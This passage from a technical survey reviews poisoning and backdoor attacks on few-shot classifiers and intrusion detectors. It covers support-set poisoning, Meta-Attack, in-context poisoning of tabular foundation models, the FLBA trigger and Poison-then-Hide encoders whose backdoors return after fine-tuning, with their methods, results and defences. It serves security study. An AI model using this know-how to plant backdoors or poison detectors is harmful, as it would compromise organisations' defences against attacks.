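| 5 | 92.08% |
| 9 | 90.49% |
| 34 | 69.76% |

On the original dataset, five-class accuracy was 93.45% with one example per class, 94.11% with five and 96.56% with ten. Abualhassan and colleagues don't report how many examples per class they used on the second dataset, but five-class accuracy there was between one and five percentage points lower, depending on which of these figures is the right comparison. Most of the fall to 69.76% is therefore associated with the number of classes rather than the change of network.

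The 34-class test is still closer to real use, because a company doesn't know in advance which five kinds of traffic it will see. Some of the errors may be harmless, since CICIoT2023 includes several variants of the same flood, and mistaking one for another would still raise an alarm. The result also may not apply to single flows, because Abualhassan and colleagues turned groups of traffic records into images and labeled each image with the most common class in its group. The detector therefore based each decision on several records, some of which may have belonged to another class.

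They also tested how much the encoder contributes. They trained it partly by self-supervision, which needs no labels, teaching it to give an image and its rotated copies similar embeddings. Without self-supervision in the later few-shot training, ten examples per class gave 92.32% accuracy, less than one example per class gave with it. A better encoder therefore improved accuracy more than nine additional examples per class did, and it might be hard to make up for a damaged encoder, including one with a hidden backdoor, by supplying good examples.

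When an encoder does badly on a new network, the obvious remedy is to label some local traffic. Niknami and colleagues report that fine-tuning with five examples per class improved accuracy after they moved their detector from one dataset to another. A company that does this relies on a few local examples to adapt its detector, so a mistake in them does more harm than it would if the encoder already suited the network.

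### Wrong labels

A detector in use has to keep learning new attacks without forgetting the old ones. In *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Di Monda, Montieri and colleagues (2024) built one that adds each new class of attack as it appears, using a few labelled examples. It achieved an F1 above 98% on the new attacks and above 94% on the old ones.

In *Network Intrusion Detection Adaptability under Spurious Labels*, Zhao, Di Monda and colleagues (2026) examine what happens to few-shot detectors when some labels are wrong. They point out that most studies assume the few labels for a new attack are correct. In practice these labels often come from rough rules or automated scripts, which make mistakes. They knew of no earlier work on wrong labels in few-shot detectors that add classes over time.

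One study tested shares of wrong labels from 10% to 50% on three datasets. Its system first removes the flows it identifies as mislabelled. It then estimates how the embeddings of the remaining flows are distributed, corrects the estimate with statistics from older and larger classes, and generates artificial embeddings to replace the removed flows. F1 on new attacks was up to 52% higher than for the same kind of detector without this process.

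This is the largest gain they observed, and it is only a rough measure of the damage from wrong labels, because the artificial embeddings may themselves improve performance and the removal step may miss some of the bad flows. Still, it shows that wrong labels can greatly reduce a few-shot detector's performance on new attacks. The range of wrong-label shares they tested is also less extreme than it sounds, since one wrong label among five is already 20%.

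Zhao and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to the small size of the set, because correct labels dilute the wrong ones in a large dataset. For a detector that averages its examples, as in the worked example, a larger set reduces the effect of a fixed number of wrong labels, but not of a fixed share.

They name deliberate label flipping, alongside accidents, as a possible cause of wrong labels. An attacker who can flip a few labels will choose the most damaging ones, so accidental errors probably do less damage than the same number of deliberate errors could. The damage may also last. At each update, Zhao and colleagues' detector uses its previous version as a teacher for the next one, so a mistake that gets past the filter could pass from version to version.

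### Poisoned web traffic

An experiment on web traffic seems to contradict the idea that less training data makes poisoning easier. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Limited Heterogeneous Training Data*, developed a detector for companies that run many websites. It uses meta-learning to train a general model on several sites, then adapts that model to a new site with as little as five minutes of traffic. It detects anomalies and needs no labelled attacks, so it isn't few-shot in the N-way K-shot sense, but like few-shot detectors it adapts an existing model with little data.

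The training data is supposed to be benign, so an attacker can poison it by sending attack requests while the company is collecting it. Li and colleagues generated such requests with a commercial security scanner and added them, at shares of 0.1% and 1%, to the training data of two models, one trained on five minutes of traffic and the other on a full day. The five-minute model's results remained stable at both shares. At 1%, the full-day model missed many more attacks because it had learned to accept requests that resembled the added ones. An older detector without meta-learning followed the same pattern, so the difference came from the amount of data.

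Li and colleagues had not expected this and attribute it to the number of poisoned samples. They think a few scattered attack requests act like random noise, which has little effect on training, but that when there are many, some are similar enough to form a cluster, which the model learns as a pattern.

The experiment shows that for a model trained by gradient descent, the same poison share can do less harm in a smaller dataset, which is not the case with the averages in a prototypical network. It doesn't show that a small dataset can withstand as many poisoned requests as a large one, because the poison counts were so different. If requests arrive at a steady rate, a day contains 288 times as many as five minutes, so the same share means 288 times as many poisoned requests. One percent of a day's traffic equals more than 14 minutes of requests, nearly three times the whole five-minute set.

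It also provides little evidence about a support set of five. Five minutes of traffic on a busy website contains many requests, so poisoning 1% of them leaves almost all of them clean. With only five examples in a class, there may be too few good ones for a bad one to be treated as noise.

The same effect appeared when Li and colleagues ran the detector on two live services for a month, retraining it at intervals. On one service, the version trained on a full day of traffic did worse on the 14th and 30th days than the version trained on five minutes. They found that the full day's traffic contained many attack requests that the company's web firewall had failed to block. These were ordinary attacks, not ones planted for the experiment, which shows that training data can be poisoned even when no attacker is targeting the detector.

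The short window probably helped because fewer attacks fell within it. An attacker who doesn't know when the company collects its data will usually miss a five-minute window. If the attacker knows the time, though, they could concentrate requests there and reach a poison share far above 1%, with much less effort than attacking all day.

### Poisoning borrowed data

Alhussien and Aleroud (2023) tested deliberate poisoning of few-shot intrusion detectors in *A Novel Poisoning Attack on Few-Shot based Network Intrusion Detection*. In their scenario, an organisation has only a few labelled examples of its own, so it adds labelled data from outside. The attacker corrupts the outside data without needing access to the organisation's network or its analysts.

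The attacker starts from one attack record, creates a small, varied cluster of other attack records and normal records around it, and uses the cluster to poison the original record. The attacker then injects such poisoned records into the training data. The organisation builds its model by combining data from the poisoned source with its own few examples. Alhussien and Aleroud measured the effect with an anomaly-based detector.

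Mixing attacks and normal traffic around one record would plausibly blur the boundary between them there. This resembles feature collision, which keeps every label correct, but the paper's abstract doesn't specify whether the poisoned records are correctly labeled.

The abstract reports that the attack is effective against few-shot intrusion detection. It doesn't name the dataset or give the share of poisoned data or the size of the effect, so "effective" could mean anything from a modest loss of accuracy to a detector that misses most attacks. It also doesn't mention a comparison with a detector trained on a large dataset of its own. Without that comparison, the result supports the claim that attackers can poison a few-shot detector through borrowed data, but not the claim that few-shot learning makes poisoning easier.

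The scenario does change how much protection an organisation gets from checking its own examples. Suppose it has 25 carefully verified flows and adds 10,000 from an outside source, of which an attacker has corrupted 1%. There are then 100 corrupted flows, four for every verified one. How much harm they do depends on the weight each source has in training. If every flow has equal weight, the organisation's own examples carry only 0.25% of the total, and checking them more carefully would hardly help.

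## Poisoning the labelled examples directly: the 2022 Cambridge experiments

The most detailed tests of support-set poisoning used images instead of network traffic. Oldewage and colleagues at the University of Cambridge made small changes to the labelled images from which a few-shot classifier learns and measured how many later images it misclassified. They left the labels correct, so this is clean-label poisoning. The attacker aims to make the classifier useless in general, rather than to have one particular image misclassified.

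### How the attacker chooses the changes

Oldewage and colleagues call their method adversarial support poisoning. The attacker can alter some of the support images, but can change each pixel only by a limited amount, so that a person would still see the original picture. The attacker also needs a working copy of the classifier and some labelled images that stand in for future queries, called seed queries. The task is then to solve

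$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x^*,\, g(x+\delta,\, y)),\; y^*\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the support images and their labels, and $\delta$ is the set of changes, which is zero for any image the attacker can't alter. The adaptation step $g$ turns a support set into settings that the classifier $f$ uses to label the seed queries $x^*$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures the classifier's errors against the true labels $y^*$. The constraint limits the change to each pixel to at most $\epsilon$. The attacker looks for small changes to the support images that make a classifier trained on them as wrong as possible about other images.

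The attacker starts with small random changes to the images, adapts the classifier to the altered images and measures its loss on the seed queries. The attacker then backpropagates the loss through the classifier and the adaptation step to find the direction in which changing each altered pixel would increase the loss. The attacker moves each pixel slightly in that direction, reduces any change larger than $\epsilon$ to that limit, and repeats the process, 100 times in the main test. Each round considers all the altered images together, so their effects can add up. In a prototypical network, for example, the altered images of one class could all shift its prototype in the same direction.

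To find out how much this joint calculation adds, Oldewage and colleagues compared it with a simpler method, the swap attack. It begins with ordinary evasion. The attacker takes a classifier that has already adapted to clean examples and alters each query image so that the classifier gets it wrong:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x^*+\delta,\, g(x,\, y)),\; y^*\big)$$

The attacker then puts these images into the support set with their correct labels. This takes less computation because it skips the adaptation step. The attack should also be weaker, since the attacker designs each image to be misclassified, not to mislead a classifier that learns from it.

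### Attacking a known classifier

The main target was Simple CNAPs, an image classifier that compares queries with class prototypes. It also uses the support set to adjust its encoder, through extra layers that rescale the encoder's internal values. One altered support image can therefore affect both the prototype of its class and the embeddings of every other image.

In a white-box test, Oldewage and colleagues altered 20% of the examples in every class, changing each pixel by at most 5% of its range. The tasks came from Meta-Dataset, a collection of image datasets in which a support set can contain up to 500 images, so 20% can be as many as 100. The table gives the accuracy for six of the ten datasets in the paper's appendix and the average for all ten.

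| Images | No attack | Joint attack, seed queries | Joint attack, new queries | Swap attack, new queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 78.5% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 65.3% |
| Birds | 71.4% | 1.8% | 8.9% | 50.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 53.5% | 2.4% | 7.7% | 25.0% |
| ImageNet photographs | 52.2% | 1.5% | 14.8% | 42.8% |
| Flowers | 89.1% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 78.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 90.3% | 58.8% | 68.9% | 85.8% |
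| Average of ten datasets | 65.3% | 11.7% | 21.3% | 51.2% |

The joint attack lowered accuracy by 44 percentage points on average, about three times as much as the swap attack. Most of the damage carried over from the seed queries to new ones, so the attacker doesn't need to know which images the classifier will see later. The effect varied a lot between datasets, and the classifier still recognised more than two-thirds of the handwritten digits. Oldewage and colleagues report similar outcomes for MAML and for ordinary prototypical networks, but their tables cover only Simple CNAPs.

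### Moving the attack to another encoder

Oldewage and colleagues then tested transfer attacks, using Simple CNAPs with an encoder they call A as the substitute. One target used the same encoder with its adjustable layers switched off. The other used encoder B, which had the same basic design and similar training on the same data, but no adjustable layers. An attacker would face much larger differences in practice.

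They used CIFAR-100, altered half of the support set and let each pixel change by up to 30%, six times the limit in the white-box test:

| Classifier | No attack | Joint attack | Swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A, used to compute the attack | 54.5% | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| Encoder A, adjustable layers off | 50.5% | 32.7% | 28.2% |
| Encoder B | 40.1% | 28.9% | 29.9% |

The joint attack greatly reduced the accuracy of the classifier used to compute it, but was no more effective than the swap attack on the other two. Both attacks still lowered encoder B's accuracy by 10 or 11 percentage points, more than a quarter of its original accuracy. When the attacker altered the whole support set, encoder B's accuracy fell from 39.1% to 10.2% under the joint attack and to 9.0% under the swap attack. Transfer therefore failed only partly, and mainly when enough clean examples remained.

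In a further test on ImageNet photographs, with a pixel limit of 10%, the swap attack unexpectedly did less damage to the encoder used to compute it than to encoder B. Accuracy fell by 3 points on the first, from 54.1% to 50.9%, and by 10 points on encoder B, from 45.7% to 35.7%. An attacker who tested it on a substitute encoder might wrongly conclude that it was useless.

### Two explanations and four attempted remedies

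Oldewage and colleagues considered two explanations for the poor transfer. The first is a mismatch between the models, which also hinders feature collision. A change that pushes a prototype towards the wrong class in one encoder may not do so in another. The second is overfitting. The attacker may have tuned the changes so closely to one encoder, or to the clean images in one support set, that they work only with that encoder or those images.

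To reduce the mismatch, they replaced the labels of the substitute's support images with the labels the target gave them, so that the substitute learned boundaries more like the target's. The joint attack then brought encoder B down to 19.2%, compared with 28.9% before the change, but the swap attack also improved, to 21.4%. They judge the remaining difference between the two attacks not significant, although their 95% intervals narrowly fail to overlap.

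They also tried starting the joint attack from the images that ordinary evasion produces, in case its own starting point made the changes too specific to one encoder. On the ImageNet photographs with a pixel limit of 30%, encoder B was at 36.4% with this change and 36.1% without it.

The researchers tried two remedies for overfitting. First, they kept exchanging the clean images in the support set during the calculation, so that the changes couldn't depend on particular neighbours. With half the set altered, the joint attack still did no better than before. Second, they used dropout, which randomly switches off or disturbs parts of the substitute's adjustable layers. This lowered accuracy on encoder B by at most about two and a half points more, and the joint attack still did not significantly outperform the swap attack.

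Only the relabelling made much difference, which suggests that mismatch matters more than overfitting. But mismatch doesn't explain why the joint attack lost its advantage over the swap attack. Oldewage and colleagues suggest that the clean part of the support set may also matter. Simple CNAPs adjusts its encoder using a summary of the whole set, and a different encoder may summarise the clean images so differently that the altered ones no longer have their intended effect.

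### Private and public encoders

These results are fairly encouraging for a defender who keeps the encoder private. When Oldewage and colleagues altered 20% of the support set and exchanged the clean images during the calculation, the transferred joint attack reduced encoder B's accuracy only from 55.1% to 51.7%, while the swap attack reduced it to 48.4%. Keeping the encoder private removes most of the joint attack's effect, but the simpler swap attack still does some harm.

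Some of this protection disappears if outsiders can see how the detector classifies traffic. The relabelling used only the labels the target gave to the support images and needed no access to its parameters. An intrusion detector that visibly blocks some connections and allows others would reveal similar information, although an attacker might need many attempts to collect it.

A defender who downloads a public encoder has to assume that the attacker has the same one. That brings the attacker closer to the white-box test, in which accuracy fell by 44 points on average. But in that test the attacker also knew how the classifier adapts and which clean images were in the support set, and a company can keep both secret. Tan, Chong and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers*, designed an attack that depends less on the other images in the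 support set. Their attacker replaces all the support images of one class and optimises the replacements against new images of the other classes at every step, so that they should work alongside any of them. The paper is mainly about detecting such altered support sets.

Changing a public encoder before use may also help. Just switching off encoder A's adjustable layers raised accuracy under the joint attack from 3.6% to 32.7%. Fine-tuning the encoder on private traffic might have a similar effect, but an attacker who expected this could compute the changes on several variants of the encoder at once. Some researchers therefore don't rely on secrecy. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows the model and all the data and can change a limited number of support examples in any way, including their labels.

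### The earlier Meta-Attack

Oldewage and colleagues believed that they were the first to poison trained few-shot classifiers. In fact, Xu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, had already done so with a method known as Meta-Attack. It also follows the loss back through the adaptation step, but doesn't need seed queries. The attacker instead measures how badly the adapted classifier does on the original, unaltered support images:

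$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x,\, g(x+\delta,\, y)),\; y\big)$$

Meta-Attack also limits how many images the attacker can alter. The attacker tries altering each image in turn, keeps the one that does the most damage, and then looks for the best image to alter alongside it.

Xu and colleagues tested the attack on 5-way 5-shot tasks, the same size as the company's 25 flows. On Mini-Imagenet, a set of small colour photographs, each pixel could change by about 3% of its range. MAML's accuracy there fell as follows:

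| Altered images out of 25 | One adaptation step | Ten adaptation steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 48.2% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 25.6% | 40.6% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 22.8% |

Altering one image out of 25 therefore lowered accuracy by 15 points with one adaptation step and by 10 points with ten. Random noise of the same size on one image lowered it by less than half a point, so the larger drop came from the choice of changes. With ten altered images, MAML did slightly worse than the same network adapted from random parameters, so the attack had cancelled the benefit of pretraining. These figures include only tasks on which MAML initially scored above 55%. Handwritten characters were harder to attack. One altered image reduced accuracy only from 99.0% to 96.2% with one adaptation step, although each pixel could change by up to 30% of its range.

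Xu and colleagues conclude that few-shot learners are more vulnerable to poisoning because they adapt to few examples in few steps. Their experiments show that very few altered images are enough to poison a few-shot learner, but they didn't run the same attack on a classifier trained on a large dataset for comparison. They tested only the white-box setting and left black-box attacks for later work. The transfer results of Oldewage and colleagues give reason to expect that Meta-Attack would be weaker against an unknown encoder, although the two methods differ.

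### Later tests on tables and network traffic

Two studies from 2026 examine tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, a newer kind of model that also learns from labelled examples without retraining. These models are pretrained on many tables. For a new task, they take a set of labelled rows, called the context, and use it to predict the label of another row. The context does the same job as a support set but is usually much larger.

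In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) gave two such models, TabPFN and TabICL, 2,000 labelled flows from CIC-IDS2017. When they corrupted 10% of the labels by marking attacks as benign, both models remained over 99% accurate. At 20%, TabPFN was still 98.9% accurate, while TabICL fell to 88.2% on average, with large differences between runs.

They then tested an attacker who can only influence which genuine, correctly labelled flows enter the context. This is close to the botnet operator who decides what the analysts see. The attacker favoured flows that lay near the other class. Even when these made up 20% of the context, accuracy did not systematically decline on either CIC-IDS2017 or N-BaIoT, a dataset of botnet traffic from internet-connected devices.

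This is reassuring for large contexts, but it doesn't settle the botnet operator's case. With 2,000 rows, the remaining 80% are still 1,600 ordinary examples, while an operator may supply every example of a new attack. Nassiri and colleagues also took the same number of unusual flows from both classes, so the effects may have partly cancelled out. A real attacker would mostly influence the attack class, and might choose flows far from the boundary, like the one at 35 in the worked calculation. In the team's tests, planting a hidden trigger was much more effective.

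*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) shows how little an attacker needs to know if they can add falsely labelled rows. The attacker picks a row for the model to misclassify and adds an exact copy of it to the context with the wrong label. Across 30 datasets, none of them network traffic, one copy among at most 2,400 rows reversed 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies reversed almost all of them, while predictions for other rows hardly changed.

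The attacker didn't need a copy of the model, its parameters or its predictions, and the same row worked against two different designs, so keeping the encoder private would not have helped. The attack depends on access to the stored labels and on knowing the target row's features in advance. Those features are harder to predict exactly for flows than for images, because timing and the victim's replies vary slightly. Alparslan tested only exact copies, so it remains unclear how close a poisoned flow would have to be to the target.

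### Why traffic may behave differently

None of these studies applied the joint attack to network traffic, and there is reason to doubt it would work as well there. Flows are harder to alter than pixels, partly because their features depend on one another. A packet rate, for example, is the number of packets divided by the duration. If the attack raises the rate without changing the other two, no real connection can produce the resulting record.

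The victim's replies, which the attacker only partly controls, can also be among the most informative parts of the record. Before their tests, Nassiri and colleagues removed seven features from CIC-IDS2017 because a single threshold on any one of them could separate attacks from benign traffic with over 97% accuracy. Four of the seven describe the reply packets, which come from the victim in an attack on a server. Two of the others are the standard deviation of the packet length and its square, the variance. Some of the most informative features are therefore the hardest for an attacker to adjust independently.

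The attacker's remaining freedom depends on the type of traffic. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), a study of evading intrusion detectors, describes the common network protocols UDP and ICMP as significantly more constrained than other traffic. A poisoning attacker would have to add such constraints to the optimisation problem and then produce real connections whose records match the solution, and each step is likely to weaken the attack.

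In one respect, though, an attacker has more freedom with traffic than with images. The pixel limit exists because a person would notice a badly distorted picture. Analysts label a flow by what the connection did and may not care whether it lasted two seconds or two minutes. An attacker could therefore change the controllable features by far more than 5%, as long as the attack still works.

The attacker would also find it hard to alter 20% of every class, as in the white-box test of Oldewage and colleagues, because one of the classes is benign traffic. Xu and colleagues' tests on single classes are closer to what an attacker could do. When they altered all five support images of one class, MAML recognised only about 10% of new, unaltered images of that class. Prototypical networks also did much worse on a class whose own examples were altered, but altering another class's examples hardly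 affected them. If traffic behaved the same way, a botnet operator could hide the botnet by shaping the five flows that the analysts collect from it. To make a prototypical network miss someone else's attack, the operator would also need access to that attack's examples.

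## Hidden triggers in small labelled sets and pretrained encoders

The attacks in the previous section made classifiers worse on ordinary queries, so a defender could detect the damage by testing. A backdoor would pass such a test, but researchers have found it harder to plant one in a small support set than in a large dataset. *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested six well-known backdoor methods on 5-way 5-shot image tasks, and none both succeeded reliably and preserved accuracy on ordinary images.

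### Six standard methods on 25 images

In four of the methods, the attacker adds a trigger to some training images and relabels them as the target class, which is the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered images. BadNet uses a patch, Blended an overlay, Refool a reflection and WaNet a slight warping of the image. The other two, Label-Consistent and TUAP, add a visible trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct.

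The table gives the attack success rates on three few-shot methods, followed by the accuracy of the same methods on clean images. Baseline++ trains a new final layer on the support set. With five classes, chance would produce a success rate of about 20%.

| Attack | Success, Baseline++ | Success, MAML | Success, prototypical network | Accuracy, Baseline++ | Accuracy, MAML | Accuracy, prototypical network |
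|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 19.2% | 18.1% | 17.3% | 71.4% | 65.2% | 69.9% |
| BadNet | 36.2% | 50.4% | 20.6% | 64.4% | 53.6% | 49.9% |
| Blended | 52.3% | 65.6% | 21.1% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 50.5% |
| Refool | 69.8% | 50.4% | 17.1% | 65.3% | 54.1% | 51.1% |
| WaNet | 59.7% | 44.0% | 20.7% | 46.2% | 54.0% | 26.3% |
| Label-Consistent | 14.5% | 26.4% | – | 55.1% | 62.3% | – |
| TUAP | 34.8% | 77.1% | – | 64.9% | 58.6% | – |

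On prototypical networks, the four methods with false labels did no better than chance, although the false labels lowered accuracy by between 19 and 44 points. The two methods with correct labels don't apply to these networks because they need a trained classifier to compute their changes.

Liu and colleagues use the embeddings to explain the poor results. An image with a standard trigger lies close to the same image without it, and 25 examples are too few to teach a classifier the difference. If the attacker alters only a few images, the classifier learns the real classes but not the trigger. Altering more images teaches it the trigger but makes it worse at the real classes.

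The small set also makes tampering easier to see. Attackers usually poison less than 10% of a large dataset, and nobody looks at every image in it. When a class has five images, a person will probably notice a wolf labelled as a bowl.

But some of the standard methods came close to working. TUAP succeeded 77.1% of the time on MAML, and Refool reached 69.8% on Baseline++ but lowered accuracy by six points. On tieredImageNet, a second image collection, the best of the earlier methods reached 75.6%. Liu and colleagues criticize such methods for their visible triggers, but this objection is weaker for network traffic, where a slightly unusual packet size wouldn't stand out the way a patch on a photograph does.

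### A trigger designed for the encoder

Liu and colleagues then developed their own attack, the Few-shot Learning Backdoor Attack (FLBA). Instead of using a fixed pattern, the attacker computes a trigger $t$ that moves images as far as possible from their normal embeddings:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \sum_{x} d\big(f_\phi(x),\; f_\phi(x \oplus t)\big)$$

Here $x \oplus t$ is the image $x$ with the trigger pasted onto it, $f_\phi$ is the encoder and $d$ is the cosine distance. Triggered images then lie in a region of the embedding space that ordinary images don't occupy, and a classifier can learn to tell the two apart with very little data.

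The trigger never appears in the support set. The attacker makes small changes to all 25 support images, altering each pixel by at most 3% of its range and leaving the labels correct. These changes move the target class's embeddings towards those of triggered images and the other four classes' embeddings away from them. In a prototypical network, this shifts the target's prototype towards the embeddings of triggered queries. An extra term in the calculation of the changes keeps each image near its original embedding, so that the classifier still recognises ordinary images. At test time, the attacker pastes the trigger onto a query as a visible patch covering about 4% of the picture.

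Liu and colleagues tested FLBA on nine few-shot methods:

| Method | Type | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, FLBA | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline++ | Fine-tuning | 71.4% | 65.5% | 89.1% |
| Negcos | Fine-tuning | 78.7% | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| SKD | Fine-tuning | 66.4% | 60.2% | 60.4% |
| R2D2 | Meta-learning | 73.7% | 61.1% | 87.3% |
| MAML | Meta-learning | 65.2% | 63.6% | 81.2% |
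| LEO | Meta-learning | 69.3% | 53.9% | 79.3% |
| RENet | Metric | 69.1% | 66.7% | 68.2% |
| DN4 | Metric | 75.2% | 62.3% | 60.6% |
| Prototypical network | Metric | 69.9% | 61.6% | 60.1% |

Metric methods, which compare a query with the support examples directly, resisted attack better than most other methods. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because these methods train nothing on the support set. On MAML, FLBA beat TUAP by only four points, so its main advantages there were the hidden trigger and the smaller loss of accuracy.

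Liu and colleagues say that the attack preserves clean accuracy, but for LEO it fell by 15 points. A defender would notice such a drop only with a reliable baseline for comparison, and new intrusion detectors often lack one.

A better encoder made the attack more effective. With four versions of CLIP, an image encoder trained on a much larger collection, FLBA succeeded between 81.8% and 99.9% of the time, while clean accuracy stayed between 86.6% and 95.9%. Its success rate also rose with the number of examples per class, from 77.1% with one example, and levelled off above fifteen. The attacker altered every image, so larger sets contained no clean images to weaken the attack.

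### What the attacker has to know and control

FLBA depends on the strong assumptions that the attacker has the victim's encoder, knows which few-shot method the victim uses and can alter the whole support set. The attack poisons only 25 examples, but they make up the entire support set. By comparison, *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) reports planting backdoors in conventionally trained network detectors by poisoning 1% or less of the data. FLBA shows that an attack can work with very few poisoned examples, but it doesn't show that the attack would work if only a small share of the support set were poisoned.

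Liu and colleagues defend the assumption of full control by pointing out that people who can't collect enough trusted examples will take them from untrusted sources, much as in Alhussien and Aleroud's scenario of borrowed traffic data. They also tested partial control. On Baseline++, altering only the five images of the target class gave a success rate of 54.0%, while altering only the other 20 gave 73.8% and lowered accuracy by just two points.

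The second figure is more relevant to intrusion detection. A botnet operator wants triggered traffic to pass as benign, so benign traffic is the target class, and its five flows are the hardest for an outsider to alter. The 73.8% would correspond to an attacker who had produced all 20 attack flows in the company's support set. An operator who had produced only the five botnet flows would probably do worse, since success rose with the number of altered images.

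Keeping the encoder private stopped the attack almost completely. When Liu and colleagues computed the altered images on one encoder and used them on another, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time on average, the same as chance. Computing the images on several encoders at once raised this to just over 40%. A private encoder gave less protection against the attacks of Oldewage and colleagues, which still cut the second encoder's accuracy by more than a quarter. Attacks that lower overall accuracy may transfer more easily than a backdoor because any large enough error counts as success.

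Three defences had little effect. Liu and colleagues retrained the infected classifier for ten epochs (passes through the data) on clean versions of the original support images, and the backdoor still worked more than 80% of the time, or 77.5% when they used new images from another dataset. Changing the brightness, contrast, saturation or hue lowered the success rate by about one percentage point at most. Neural Cleanse, a program that searches a model for a small pattern that sends every input to one class, gave the infected classifier a score of 0.67, well below its alarm threshold of 2. None of these defences examines the embeddings of the support set, where the attack leaves traces.

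All of these tests used images. A trigger in network traffic would have the same constraints as any other altered flow, and the most effective trigger for a given encoder might be impossible to produce in a real connection.

### A backdoor that returns after fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues assumed that the encoder was clean, since victims can download one from a reputable source. An attacker who publishes a tampered encoder needs no access to the support set, but the backdoor has to survive any changes the victim then makes to the encoder, and early versions often didn't. In *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019), the victim copies most of a published network and retrains only its later layers, which leaves a backdoor in the earlier layers intact. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues note in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) that this attack's success rate drops from 99% to 0% when the victim retrains every layer.

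Their own attack is meant to survive such retraining and to stay inactive until then, so that tests of the published encoder don't reveal it. The attacker needs some data that resembles the victim's task, and uses it to fine-tune several copies of the encoder in ways victims might, then computes a faint trigger that works on all of them. Next, the attacker trains the encoder on the real task and the backdoor together, trains it to stop responding to the trigger, and publishes it. When a victim fine-tunes the encoder on clean data, the response to the trigger returns.

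Jin and colleagues don't claim to know exactly why the backdoor came back, but they found that it came back more strongly if the encoder had learned the real task well during poisoning. This may mean that the backdoor and the task rely on the same features, which fine-tuning preserves.

They tested the attack on house numbers (SVHN), aerial and satellite scenes in 45 classes (RESISC) and tissue samples with or without a tumour (Camelyon17). The last column gives the best result of the earlier targeted attacks they ran for comparison:

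| Images and encoder | Success before fine-tuning | Success after fine-tuning | Best earlier attack after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 7.2% | 54.1% | 53.8% |
| RESISC, ResNet-50 | 0.01% | 87.1% | 22.4% |
| RESISC, CLIP | 6.1% | 60.4% | 2.1% |
| Camelyon17, ResNet-50 | 57.6% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Camelyon17, CLIP | 12.9% | 73.3% | 59.9% |

The improvement over earlier attacks is large on RESISC but small or absent on the house numbers and on Camelyon17 with ResNet-50. The Camelyon17 figures also overstate the attack's success, because there are only two classes and the figures include images that the classifier would have put in the target class anyway. Jin and colleagues therefore added a stricter measure that counts only predictions the trigger changes. On tissue samples from a hospital absent from the victim's data, the trigger changed 71.8% of predictions with ResNet-50,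 compared with 63.3% for the best earlier attack.

The low success rates before fine-tuning also don't rule out that the backdoor was still present in the embeddings, where prototypes or a newly trained head might pick it up without any fine-tuning of the encoder. On RESISC, the hidden ResNet-50 encoders classified only 2.1% of clean images correctly, about what guessing among 45 classes would give, and their final layer couldn't recognise the target class with or without a trigger.

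The attacker also has to guess the victim's task fairly closely. The trigger still changed 87.5% of predictions when the attacker used RESISC images and the victim used a different collection of aerial scenes. But the rate fell from 45.2% to 0.04% when the attacker prepared the encoder on photographed house numbers and the victim fine-tuned it on handwritten digits, even though the ten classes were the same. Traffic from two company networks may differ by less or more than these digit datasets do, and nobody has measured the effect for traffic. The backdoor also disappeared when the victim's data contained correctly labelled copies of all the images the attacker had poisoned.

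Most of the defences Jin and colleagues tried didn't remove the backdoor permanently. MIMIC, which retrains the encoder to imitate a clean one, reduced the attack's success rate to below 4%, but further clean fine-tuning brought it back to as much as 47%. When they pruned rarely used parts of the encoder before fine-tuning, the rate was still 60%. The exception was CLIP-Inspector, which works only for CLIP. It flagged all five tampered CLIP encoders and reduced the success rate to 2.2% while keeping accuracy at 95.1%.

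### Whether a few clean examples remove less

A detector that computes prototypes from a frozen encoder leaves any backdoor in that encoder intact. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) observes that attacks on encoders normally assume the victim freezes the encoder and trains only the classifier, and it recommends fine-tuning the whole model as a defence. Many few-shot detectors keep the encoder frozen, as those attacks assume, so an attacker might not need a method as elaborate as Poison-then-Hide.

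*Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning* (Chen, Golubchik and Paolieri, 2020) reports the closest test for methods that do change the encoder, such as MAML. In federated learning, several users train a shared model by exchanging updates instead of data. The study used Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML. One of the four users, the attacker, sent a single poisoned update that taught the model to assign marked images of certain classes to a target class. The other users then adapted the model to their own tasks with five clean examples for each of five classes.

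After this update, the backdoor worked on about 80% of new handwritten characters and 50% of new photographs. Running ten times the usual number of adaptation steps hardly changed either figure. The success rate fell by about 10 percentage points on characters and 20 on photographs when the support set included correctly labelled images from the classes the attacker was misusing.

Chen and colleagues also had the honest users keep training the shared model on many more clean tasks. This reduced the attack's success rate to 50% on characters, but only to 43% on photographs. At least on characters, the extensive retraining removed much more of the backdoor than few-shot adaptation did.

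This attack works only if the target class is among the victim's classes, and an attacker usually can't count on that when the victim will be learning new classes. The requirement is easier to meet in intrusion detection because benign traffic is a class in every task.

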